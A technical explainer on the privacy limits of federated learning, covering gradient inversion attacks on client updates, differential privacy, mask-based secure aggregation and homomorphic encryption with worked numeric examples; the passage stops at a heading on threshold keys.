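# The limits of secure multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves in federated learning

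## How federated aggregation works and where an update can be read

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, which may be phones or organisations such as hospitals and banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server an update, which contains the result of that training but none of the data itself. The server combines the updates of many clients into a new version of the shared model and sends it out, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Text typed on phones is excellent for training a keyboard model, but it includes passwords and private messages. Google now trains models for its Gboard keyboard with federated learning, and Apple has used it for its own keyboard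 and for recognising "Hey Siri".

The training data never leaves the client, but anyone who reads the update computed from it can often infer information about that data. Three techniques can keep the server from reading individual updates: secure multiparty computation (here mostly the secure aggregation protocol), homomorphic encryption, which allows encrypted numbers to be added, and secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated programs. Each protects an update along only part of its path.

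### One training round

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps. First, the server selects clients; a phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, the selected clients download the current model weights (the numbers that define the model) and a training program. Third, each client runs that program on its local data. Fourth, the server collects and combines the results, perhaps dropping the slowest devices. Fifth, the server applies the combined result to the shared model. By the survey's rough figures for phones, 50 to 5,000 devices take part in a round, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

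The two standard algorithms differ in how much computation the client does before it sends a result to the server. In what follows, $w_t$ is the weights at the start of round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total across the clients in the round. $F_k(w)$ is the average loss, a measure of error, on client $k$'s examples. Its gradient $\nabla F_k(w)$ has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

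In federated stochastic gradient descent, or FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$ and returns it. The server takes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

In federated averaging, or FedAvg, the client takes many steps by itself. It starts from $w^k = w_t$, splits its data into small batches $b$, and for each batch performs

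$$w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta\, \nabla \ell(w^k; b)$$

where $\ell(w^k; b)$ is the average loss on the batch. With batches of size $B$ and $E$ passes through the data, that makes $E\,n_k/B$ local steps, so a client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps before it sends anything. The server then averages the resulting models:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$$

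The second form follows because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one. If each client takes just one step on all its data, then $\Delta_k = -\eta g_k$ and FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. FedAvg is preferable because it reduces communication; McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with it than with FedSGD. The distinction between the two matters when reading the attack literature because several of the strongest results concern only FedSGD.

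In both formulas, each $g_k$ or $\Delta_k$ affects the new model only through the weighted sum. The server can compute the new model without seeing any single update, so the updates can be hidden from it without changing the training.

### Where an update can be read, and by whom

An update passes through six places on its way from one client's data into a finished model. The table shows where it can be read in plain federated learning, when the only protection is ordinary encryption on the network connection.

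| Reading point | What is there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example gradient | The gradient of one training example, in the client's memory during local training | Whoever controls the device or the training program |
| Finished update on the client | The client's gradient or weight change, in plaintext, before sending | Whoever controls the device or the training program |
| Message in transit | The update, encrypted for the server | Nobody on the network without the key |
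| Server memory | The individual update, decrypted on arrival | Whoever controls the server |
| Aggregate | The weighted sum for the round | The server, and clients that compare successive models |
| Published model | The final weights | Engineers, then anyone who can open up a device that carries the model |

Training software often adds up per-example gradients without storing each one, but the quantities that make them up are still in the client's memory during training. Each round starts with a download, so a client present in two successive rounds can subtract $w_t$ from $w_{t+1}$. Under the formulas above, the difference is the aggregate (times $-\eta$ in FedSGD). Avent and colleagues point out that the published model may end up on hundreds of millions of devices. An ordinary user can only give it inputs and see its outputs, but someone who has fully compromised a device can inspect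 the weights.

The first two points are on the client, but the client does not fully control them, because the server supplied both the model and the training program.

The server's behavior therefore matters, and the literature distinguishes two kinds of server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review by Google's federated learning researchers, relates this to an attacker who cannot deploy new code on the server but can store and process everything that arrives there. A malicious server may depart from the protocol, for instance by sending clients a manipulated model whose gradients expose more than an unaltered model's would.

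Researchers disagree about which of the two kinds of server deserves more attention. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) treat the honest-but-curious server as more realistic, since clients who audit the model may notice manipulation. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that this ignores untrusted operators and compromised infrastructure, and they assume that clients apply whatever model they receive without checking it. That assumption seems safer when planning for phones that download a model overnight. The honest-but-curious results are still more informative in one respect, because they show what leaks when everyone follows the protocol.

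### Why an update reveals data

In the easiest case, an update can be read without any attack. McMahan and colleagues mention this case in a footnote of the paper that introduced federated learning. Suppose the model has one weight per vocabulary word and its input records which words occur in a text. A word that does not occur contributes nothing to the loss, so the gradient for its weight is zero. The non-zero entries of the gradient therefore show which words the user has typed.

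A single linear neuron shows the same thing for arbitrary inputs. The neuron takes an input vector $x$ and computes $z = w \cdot x + b$, with weights $w$ and a bias $b$. The rest of the network turns $z$ into a loss $L$. Let $c = \partial L/\partial z$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z$. Raising the weight $w_i$ by a small amount changes $z$ by $x_i$ times that amount, and raising $b$ changes $z$ by the amount itself. The chain rule gives

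$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c$$

The weight gradient is the input $x$ times a number $c$, and the bias gradient is $c$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns $x$ exactly, provided $c$ is not zero. If the input is $(2, 5)$ and $c = 0.3$, the client reports a weight gradient of $(0.6, 1.5)$ and a bias gradient of $0.3$, and dividing gives $(2, 5)$. This works regardless of the rest of the network, however deep it is.

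When gradients are averaged over a batch, the division gives a mixture of the examples. With a second example $(6, 1)$ and $c = 0.1$, the averaged gradients are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $0.2$, and the division gives $(3, 4)$, which is three parts the first example and one part the second. If the second $c$ is $-0.1$ instead, the result is $(0, 7)$, which does not lie between the two examples. An attacker who sees only the ratio has no obvious way to tell a real record from a mixture.

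The blurring fails more often than one might expect because many networks use the ReLU, which passes positive values of $z$ on and replaces negative ones with zero. An example with negative $z$ contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the division recovers that example exactly, no matter how many others the client averaged in. Diana and colleagues describe separating the examples in such sums as the central challenge of this line of attack.

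### Gradient inversion, from 2019 to 2026

Gradient inversion is the general name for reconstructing training data from a gradient or an update. Le Trieu Phong and colleagues had worked out the single-neuron case by 2017. What drew wide attention was a demonstration on whole networks by Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Their method starts from random noise in place of the data, computes the gradient that this dummy input would produce, and adjusts the dummy until its gradient matches the observed one:

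$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \nabla_w \ell(x', y'; w) - \nabla_w \ell(x, y; w) \right\|^2$$

The right-hand gradient is the one the client sent, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the dummy input and label. The server can compute the left-hand gradient because it has the model. Zhu and colleagues recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel, and sentences with only a few wrong words. However, their networks were randomly initialised, their batches held at most eight images, and they had altered the image network to make it smooth enough for the method.

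The search does not need to include the label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that for classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of a single example always reveals its label. The derivative of that loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k$, the predicted probability, for every wrong class and $p_k - 1$ for the right one, so only the right class has a negative derivative. Its sign can be read from the gradient of the last layer.

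Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, then removed most of the artificial conditions. They compared the direction of the two gradients and ignored their length, which shrinks as training goes on, and they favoured smooth images. The attack worked on a trained 152-layer network with an honest-but-curious server. They also proved that the neuron calculation extends to any network that begins with fully connected layers (layers in which every neuron sees the whole input), as long as the relevant derivatives are not all zero. Results varied between images, and from the same trained network the attack recovered two pictures of fish clearly but a black swan hardly at all. When the gradient was averaged over 100 small images, most were unrecognisable, but a handful could still be made out. On an untrained network, 100 local steps on a single image did not noticeably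 protect it, so FedAvg is not a safeguard in itself.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how attacks have since expanded to large batches, leakage that accumulates over several rounds, and language models. Kalikman and colleagues reconstruct text from the gradients of current transformer models, including Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3. As with the neuron, the weight gradient of a linear layer is a combination of the vectors that entered the layer. This confines those vectors to a small region, and the method searches for text whose vectors fit. Its reconstructions scored above 70% on a standard measure of word overlap, even with a little random noise added to the gradients.

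The most striking figures for an honest-but-curious server come from *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026). The attack uses division to recover the examples that some neuron isolates, then removes their contribution from the gradient, which isolates more examples to recover. Earlier attacks of this type could reach only the examples on the outer edge of the batch. The table shows the average share of a batch that the method recovered exactly, including labels, from one round with an unmanipulated model.

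| Image collection | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These numbers hold for a narrow setting in which the client sends one FedSGD gradient and the network has two layers, the first fully connected with 1,000 ReLU neurons. Most image networks start with convolutions instead. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe the passive attacker as watching an honestly trained network, but they ran the passive tests on random initial weights, so the results apply to the start of training. They leave FedAvg to future work. Recovery on ImageNet also collapses somewhere between 128 and 256 examples per batch, so batch size does protect the data, though not at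 the sizes people had assumed.

An average can mislead here, however. One attack on a batch of 256 images, using a network with ordinary random starting weights, recovered 61 images before it stalled, mostly atypical ones. This makes the privacy risk worse, since an unusual record is often the one that identifies somebody.

 

### Input privacy, output privacy and differential privacy

Gradient inversion works wherever an individual update can be read. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (CDEI, 2024), a post by a British government unit in a series written with the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes such attacks on updates from attacks on the trained model. Input privacy protects against attacks on updates by ensuring that nobody learns what each party contributed. To protect against attacks on the model, output privacy limits what the result reveals about those contributions. Avent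 and colleagues make the same distinction, between how a function is computed and what is computed.

Secure computation guarantees that nobody learns anything beyond the result. CDEI defines input privacy as preventing an adversary from learning anything about the inputs. Taken literally, that is too strong, because the result depends on the inputs and carries information about them. If a round had only one client, a flawless protocol would give the server that client's update without violating the guarantee of secure computation.

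According to NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, plain FedAvg has no input privacy because the server receives every update individually. It doesn't guarantee output privacy either, since a finished model can reveal its training data. Researchers have extracted training text from the language model GPT-2, for example, without observing its training. NIST therefore holds that a complete system must combine input and output privacy.

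The standard way to get output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a computation and bounds how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. Let $M$ be the noisy computation, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible results,

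$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) measures the permitted difference, and a smaller value means more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0$, the results are equally likely with or without the person, so they reveal nothing about that person and are useless for learning. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare failures of the bound. With $\delta = 0$, an observer who starts out 50% sure that someone's data was in the training set can end up at most about 52% sure when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and at most about 73% sure when $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is above 99.99%. These limits describe the worst case, and real attacks may stay far below them, but a large $\varepsilon$ guarantees little privacy.

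The definition doesn't specify what counts as one person's data. If $D$ and $D'$ differ in a single training example, a client with thousands of examples gets much weaker protection than if they differ in all of that client's examples. The definition also doesn't specify the observer, so a system can have one $\varepsilon$ against the server and another against people who use the model. Daly and colleagues report that Google has launched more than thirty Gboard language models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69, at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. In those systems the server adds the noise after it has combined the updates, so the bound applies to the published model and depends on the server adding the noise honestly. It doesn't protect the client against someone who reads the server's memory before the server adds the noise.

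## Secure aggregation with masks and secret sharing

The server needs only the weighted sum of a round's updates, and secure aggregation gives it that sum and nothing else. Clients add random numbers to their updates before sending them, and these numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together.

### The guarantee

Cryptographers define such a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary trusted party. Every client gives this party its vector $x_i$ in private. The party adds the vectors, tells the server the sum, and tells nobody anything else. This description is the ideal functionality. For $n$ clients, of whom a set $D$ drops out along the way, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, write it as

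$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \begin{cases} \sum_{i \notin D} x_i & \text{if } |D| \le \delta n \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest fraction of dropouts that the protocol tolerates, and $\bot$ means that the server gets nothing.

A real protocol replaces the trusted party with messages, so a security proof must show that these messages reveal no more than the trusted party would. The proof usually constructs a simulator, a program that generates a complete set of messages using only the sum and the inputs of any clients colluding with the server. If no feasible computation can distinguish the simulated messages from real ones, then anything an observer can learn from the real messages could also be learned from the information given to the simulator. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gives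 such a proof for the protocol described below. Its simulator is also given the list of clients and the stage at which any dropped out, so secure aggregation doesn't conceal who took part.

Secure aggregation does not guarantee that the data are safe, because the sum itself can reveal a lot. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), an earlier workshop paper, promises only to reveal nothing "except what is learnable from the aggregate value itself". In the model with one weight per vocabulary word, Bonawitz and colleagues point out that the sum still reveals almost every word that clients typed, though not who typed it. If one of the words is a password or a rare surname, that may be all an attacker wants. And if only one client has a non-zero value at some position, the sum there equals that client's value. Even specialists can misjudge what a sum reveals,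 and in *ACORN*, Bell and colleagues correct an earlier paper that claimed a securely computed sum of clients' keys reveals nothing about the individual keys.

### Masks that cancel

The method works on whole numbers, so clients first clip and scale their updates and round the entries into a fixed range from 0 up to some $R$. To get a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of training examples and appends that number to the result. The server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the counts, and never sees an individual client's count. All later additions are modulo $R$, so only the remainder after division by $R$ is kept.

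Each pair of clients $u < v$ agrees on a random vector $s_{u,v}$. Client $u$ adds it to its update and client $v$ subtracts it:

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the sum of the $y_u$ equals the sum of the $x_u$. The server learns nothing about $x_u$ from $y_u$ alone, because adding a uniformly random number modulo $R$ to any number gives a uniformly random result. Bonawitz and colleagues state in a lemma that the masked vectors look like random vectors with the same sum as the $x_u$.

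A mask is as long as the model, so sending one to every other client would use far too much bandwidth. Clients instead exchange short public keys through the server. In Diffie-Hellman key agreement, each of two clients combines its own private key with the other's public key to compute the same secret. The server sees both public keys but cannot compute the secret, assuming the underlying mathematical problem is hard. A pseudorandom generator then uses the secret as a seed to produce a mask with millions of entries.

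Phones often lose their connection, which complicates the scheme. If a client drops out after the others have added the masks they share with it, those masks stay in the sum and make it useless. The remaining clients could send the server the seeds for those masks, but some of them may drop out while doing so, which would require another recovery, and so on. Bonawitz and colleagues instead have each client use Shamir's secret sharing to split its private key into shares in advance, one per client. Any $t$ shares restore the key, and $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it.

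The backup creates a new problem when a client is merely slow. The server assumes that it has gone, collects the shares and reconstructs its masks. Then the late message arrives, and the server can strip the masks off and read the update. A malicious server could do this on purpose by lying about who dropped out. Each client therefore adds a second mask from a random seed $b_u$ of its own, and splits that seed into shares as well:

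$$y_u = x_u + \mathrm{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v < u} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{v,u}) \pmod R$$

PRG is the pseudorandom generator, and $s_{u,v}$ now stands for the shared seed. For each client, the server may ask for shares of either the private key or the client's own seed. An honest client never gives the server both kinds of share for the same client.

The full protocol runs as follows:

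1. Each client sends the server two public keys, one for encrypting messages to other clients and one for making masks. The server distributes them all.
2. Each client splits its masking key and its own seed into shares, encrypts each share for its recipient and sends them through the server.
3. Each client sends its masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates arrived. Clients sign this list and check one another's signatures. This step is necessary only against a malicious server.
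5. Clients send the server their shares of the seeds of everyone on the list, and their shares of the masking keys of those who dropped out after step 2. The server removes the remaining masks.

If fewer than $t$ clients respond at any step, the protocol stops and the server learns no sum.

### Three clients and one dropout

Suppose clients A, B and C each have a single number as their update, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 62, and B and C share 81.

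| Client | Update | Own mask | Pairwise masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | +37, +62 | 24 |
| B | 8 | 55 | −37, +81 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 48 | −62, −81 | 9 |

A's numbers add up to 124, which is 24 modulo 100. If all three messages arrive, they sum to 40. The server learns the three participants' own masks and subtracts their total, 123. The result is −83, or 17 modulo 100, which matches 5 + 8 + 4.

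Suppose C loses its connection before sending its message. The server adds the messages from A and B to get 24 + 7 = 31. It then asks A and B for their shares of A's and B's own masks and of C's private key. It uses C's key and the public keys of A and B to recompute the pairwise masks 62 and 81. Subtracting all four masks gives 31 − 20 − 55 − 62 − 81 = −187, which is 13 modulo 100, the sum of A's 5 and B's 8.

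With $t = 2$, the shares are points on a straight line. To share its own mask of 20, A might pick the line $20 + 3x$ and hand out its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 23, 26 and 29. Two points fix the line and thus its value at zero. One point fits a line through any starting value. (The real scheme does this modulo a large prime, so that a single share carries no information whatever.)

If C's message of 9 arrives late, the server can cancel the pairwise masks and get 9 + 62 + 81 = 152, which is 52 modulo 100. This is C's update plus C's own mask. A and B have already given up their shares of C's key and will refuse to give up their shares of C's own mask, so the update could still be any number from 0 to 99. Without this second mask, the server would have recovered C's update, 4.

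If B is working with the server, however, they can subtract B's update of 8 from the total of 13 and learn that A's update was 5. Masking can't prevent this, because the trusted party in the ideal functionality would also announce the total.

### Cost, and what Google has deployed

Bonawitz and colleagues aimed to use less than twice the traffic of sending updates in the clear. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries per update, their protocol used 1.73 times as much. Most of the extra traffic comes from longer entries rather than from cryptography, because the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can take up 26 bits and every masked entry has to be that long.

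Computation is the bigger problem. Each client shares a mask with every other client, so its work grows with the size of the round. The server has to recompute one mask for each client that stays, but one for every surviving client each time a client drops out. In a prototype with 500 clients and 100,000 entries, the server needed 2 seconds of processor time without dropouts, 62 seconds when 10% of the clients dropped out and 143 seconds at 30%.

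*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol in which each client exchanges masks and shares with only a few neighbours instead of with every other client. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. Against an honest-but-curious server, each client's overhead in a round of a billion clients is about what it previously was with a thousand. For a round of 10,000 clients, with up to 5% corrupt and 5% dropping out, Bell and colleagues calculate that each client has to communicate with only 3% of the others and is still guaranteed that its update will be summed with at least 5,000 others.

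This saving weakens the guarantee somewhat. Clients in the sparse protocol check the list of survivors only with their neighbours, so a malicious server may extract several sums over separate groups from one round. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Flamingo* that with 5,000 clients, a fifth of them corrupt and another fifth dropping out, the server could learn two sums. Each sum covers many clients, so the server is still far from reading individual updates, but it learns more than the ideal functionality allows.

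Google uses the sparse version. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a white paper on its phone keyboard, Google had used secure aggregation to train a model that decides when to correct individual keystrokes, and had launched it for English users. In June 2023 it added a language model for next-word prediction in US English, trained with both secure aggregation and differential privacy. Secure aggregation was an optional setting for each training task, and most of the keyboard's language models were evidently still trained without it. The white paper's threat model assumes that the server is honest-but-curious, that enough participants behave honestly, and that Google implemented the key exchange correctly. Beyond that, Google relies on access controls and code review. As deployed, the protocol hides individual updates from an aggregation service that runs the right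 program, but it doesn't protect users if Google decides to run a different one.

Researchers are still trying to reduce the waiting and the problems caused by dropouts. Both protocols above repeat their setup in every training round. Ma and colleagues do the setup once and let a small, randomly chosen group of clients remove the masks, which cut one training run from about three and a half hours to 40 minutes. In *Willow* (2024), by Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, each contributing client sends a single message and needn't wait for anyone. *DisAgg* (2026) has a small committee of clients compute the sum.

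### How many clients must be honest

Shamir's scheme protects a secret only while fewer than $t$ holders pool their shares. After step 2, every client holds a share of every other client's key and seed, so $t$ clients working with the server can unmask everybody without breaking the protocol in a way the others could notice.

A malicious server needs fewer colluding clients if it can send different clients different lists of survivors. In the attack Ma and colleagues describe, the server claims that all of a target client's partners have dropped out, and so obtains the keys behind the target's pairwise masks. It tells the partners that the target is still present, and so obtains the target's own seed.

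The signatures in step 4 exist to stop this, and a short calculation shows when they succeed. Clients release shares only after seeing $t$ signatures on the same list, and an honest client signs one list. Say $n_C$ of the $n$ clients are corrupt and will sign anything. Two different lists would each need at least $t - n_C$ honest signatures, and there are only $n - n_C$ honest clients to provide them. The server therefore fails if $2(t - n_C) > n - n_C$, or

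$$2t > n + n_C$$

which is the condition in the security theorem of Bonawitz and colleagues. With no corrupt clients, $t$ has to be more than half of $n$. With $t$ just above two thirds of $n$, the protocol withstands a malicious server allied with just under a third of the clients. In a round of 900 clients, that means $t = 601$ and at most 299 corrupt clients, and any sum the server learns contains at least 302 honest updates. The price is that the round fails once 300 clients drop out.

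The protocol doesn't measure how many clients are corrupt, so each client has to trust that the number is within the assumed bound. The sparse version requires slightly more trust because each client sends its shares only to its neighbours. Choosing neighbours at random makes it very unlikely that too many of them are corrupt, provided the attacker chose which clients to corrupt beforehand. *MicroSecAgg* (Guo, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2024) notes that neither the sparse protocol nor its own grouped protocol can withstand an attacker who corrupts clients after learning who is grouped with whom.

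### Clients that do not exist

An attacker can invent fake participants, known as Sybil clients, instead of recruiting real accomplices. The server is well placed to do this because clients are connected to one another only through it. Bonawitz and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the server plays every other client in the round, receives all the shares that the one real client sends out, and recovers that client's update.

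Their protocol therefore assumes a public key infrastructure, a directory run by someone other than the server, where each client registers its own key. The alternative is to assume that the server passes on the first batch of public keys honestly. Ma and colleagues object that over a whole training run, this means assuming the server is honest during setup in every round, which is practically impossible to guarantee.

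A directory stops the server from impersonating registered clients, but whether it also stops the server from registering many fake ones depends on who checks the registrations. Guo and colleagues call Sybil attacks an ongoing challenge for all secure aggregation protocols, and leave open the case in which the server adds more fake devices than the threshold allows. The Gboard system checks whether devices are genuine in order to protect Google's server from botnets. The check runs on a Google service, and *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* describes no way for a phone to verify that the other phones in its round exist.

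The assumption that the other clients are real seems to be the weakest of the assumptions about participants, because even a perfect protocol would not protect a client if it were false. If the server made up 999 of 1,000 updates, it can subtract them from the sum to get the one real client's update.

### Masks that nobody can predict

A mask hides an update only if the server cannot guess it and the client uses it only once. If a client uses the same mask $r$ in two rounds, the server can subtract one message from the other to get $(x' + r) - (x + r) = x' - x$, the change in the client's update. Reusing pairwise seeds is also unsafe when clients drop out, because the server obtains the seeds of a client that misses a round and can unmask the client's next update if it returns in the following round with the same seeds.

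Fresh masks are expensive, however, and *MicroSecAgg* is an attempt to manage without them. Each client chooses one mask $r_i$ at the start, distributes shares of it, and keeps it for the whole of training. The server reconstructs only the total of the masks. Guo and colleagues explain why plain addition would be unsafe here: if a single client is missing from one round, the difference between two totals is that client's mask. Their clients therefore put the masked value in an exponent. In round $k$, client $i$ sends

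$$H(k)^{x_i + r_i}$$

where $H(k)$ is a number that everyone can compute from the round number. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group in which recovering a large random exponent, known as computing a discrete logarithm, is infeasible. The server multiplies the messages, which adds up the exponents, and divides by $H(k)^{\sum r_i}$, which it has rebuilt from shares. What remains is $H(k)^{\sum x_i}$. The sum of the updates is small enough for the server to find this exponent by searching.

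Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, argue that the constant masks are predictable and are a security flaw. Their attacker intercepts a client's messages from two rounds, computes the discrete logarithm of each, and subtracts one result from the other. This cancels the mask and leaves the difference between the client's two updates, which the attacker can use for gradient inversion.

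The attack requires computing discrete logarithms to recover exponents that each include the large random mask, and the security of *MicroSecAgg* rests on this being infeasible. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with enough computing power to do it, and they report no experiment in which the attack succeeded. Such an attacker would also threaten the key agreement in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues. On this evidence the flaw is hypothetical. The criticism still has some merit, because a client whose mask never changes has only the exponent to protect it. Zhang and colleagues propose deriving a new mask each round from a lasting secret and the round number, as Ma and colleagues already do, which in principle adds little overhead.

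### Where an honest client's input comes from

Secure aggregation protects privacy, but a malicious client can still corrupt the result. The server cannot see individual updates, so it cannot detect one that is twice as large as it should be. *ACORN* partly addresses this by having clients attach a proof that the entries of their hidden update lie within a fixed range. Bell and colleagues report that a laptop produces the proof for 250,000 entries in under 80 seconds. The proof limits the size of an update but does not verify how the client computed it.

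Every theorem above takes an honest client's vector $x_i$ as given. The adversary may control the server and many of the other clients, but it cannot influence $x_i$. This assumption fits a survey, where people know their answers before anyone collects them. In federated learning, however, the client computes $x_i$ from a model that the server has just sent it. In *ACORN*, Bell and colleagues say that their proofs assume the server does not send chosen clients a model crafted to extract their data, as published attacks do. They suggest that clients compare hashes, short fingerprints of the model they received, before taking part. Matching hashes would show that everyone got the same model, but not that the model was harmless.

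## Homomorphic encryption of updates

Secure aggregation hides each update under a mask that cancels out in the sum. With homomorphic encryption, clients encrypt their updates and the server adds the resulting ciphertexts without being able to read them, so clients don't have to agree on masks. But somebody has to decrypt the sum, and whoever can do that may also be able to decrypt individual updates.

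### Adding numbers the server cannot read

The classic additive scheme is Pascal Paillier's, from 1999. Its public key is a number $n = pq$, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message $m$, a client picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$\mathrm{Enc}(m) = (1+n)^m \, r^n \pmod{n^2}$$

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds their messages, because the exponents add up:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(m_1)\,\mathrm{Enc}(m_2) = (1+n)^{m_1+m_2}\,(r_1r_2)^n \pmod{n^2}$$

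If $p = 3$ and $q = 5$, then $n = 15$ and $n^2 = 225$. Client A encrypts its update 5 with $r = 2$ and gets 68. Client B encrypts 8 with $r = 7$ and gets 103. The server multiplies the two ciphertexts to get 7,004, which is 29 modulo 225.

Decryption uses $\lambda$, the least common multiple of $p-1$ and $q-1$, which is 4 here. Raising a ciphertext to the power $\lambda$ removes the random part and leaves $1 + \lambda m n$. Since $29^4$ is 106 modulo 225, or $1 + 7 \times 15$, the message satisfies $4m = 7$ modulo 15. So $m$ is 13, the sum of 5 and 8. Finding $\lambda$ requires the factors of $n$, which are obvious for 15 but infeasible to compute for a number with thousands of bits.

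### What BFV and CKKS add

Recent work mostly uses lattice schemes, especially BFV, which computes exactly on whole numbers, and CKKS, which computes approximately on decimals. Their security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of finding a secret from linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would solve the equations.

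A version with single numbers shows the idea. The secret key is $s$, and all arithmetic is modulo $q$. To encrypt $m$, a client picks a random $a$ and a small error $e$, scales the message up by a factor $\Delta$, and computes

$$b = \Delta m + e - a s \pmod q$$

The ciphertext is the pair $(a, b)$. Anyone with the key can compute $b + as = \Delta m + e$ and divide by $\Delta$. The server adds pairs entry by entry, which adds the messages and also the errors. With $q = 1000$, $\Delta = 10$ and $s = 123$:

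| | Update | $a$ | $e$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 5 | 47 | 1 | 270 |
| Client B | 8 | 312 | −2 | 702 |
| Sum | 13 | 359 | −1 | 972 |

Decrypting the sum gives $972 + 359 \times 123$, which is 129 modulo 1000, and dividing by 10 gives 12.9. BFV rounds this to 13, while CKKS returns 12.9 and treats the error as part of the approximation.

In the real schemes, $a$, $b$ and $s$ are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and the problem is called Ring-LWE. A public key lets clients encrypt without knowing $s$. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026) uses polynomials with 8,192 or more coefficients, and one ciphertext carries that many entries of an update. Unlike Paillier's scheme, BFV and CKKS can also multiply encrypted numbers together. The server can therefore compute,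 for example, a median instead of an average, so that a few manipulated updates do less damage.

### One key for all clients

In the simplest arrangement, all clients share a secret key and the server has only the public key. The server adds the ciphertexts and returns the encrypted sum, which the clients decrypt. The server doesn't learn even the aggregate, which secure aggregation would reveal to it. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026) argue in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* that this fits federated learning better, because the server only coordinates the training and the clients are the ones who need the result.

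The key that decrypts the sum also decrypts every individual update. If one client gives its key to the server, the server can read every update it has stored. A server that registers a fake client would get the key without an accomplice. By contrast, secure aggregation among 900 clients can be set up to withstand 299 corrupt ones.

Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *Federated Learning*, in which each client encrypts its update with its own key for a conventional cipher and sends that key along, encrypted under the shared homomorphic key. A client who intercepts another's message can therefore decrypt the cipher key and then the update. They state that their security claims assume that all clients are honest, that none colludes with the server, and that a trusted authority generates the keys.

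*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to stop one client from learning another's cipher key by eavesdropping. The client either adds a mask to its key that only the server can remove, or wraps the encrypted key in another layer of encryption that only the server can open. Neither method protects against a server that colludes with a client, because the server removes this protection as a normal part of the protocol and could then give the result to any client with the shared key. Costa and colleagues still assume that no such collusion occurs. Ordinary encryption of the network connection should already keep clients from reading each other's messages, so the two methods address the easier half of the problem.

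### Threshold keys

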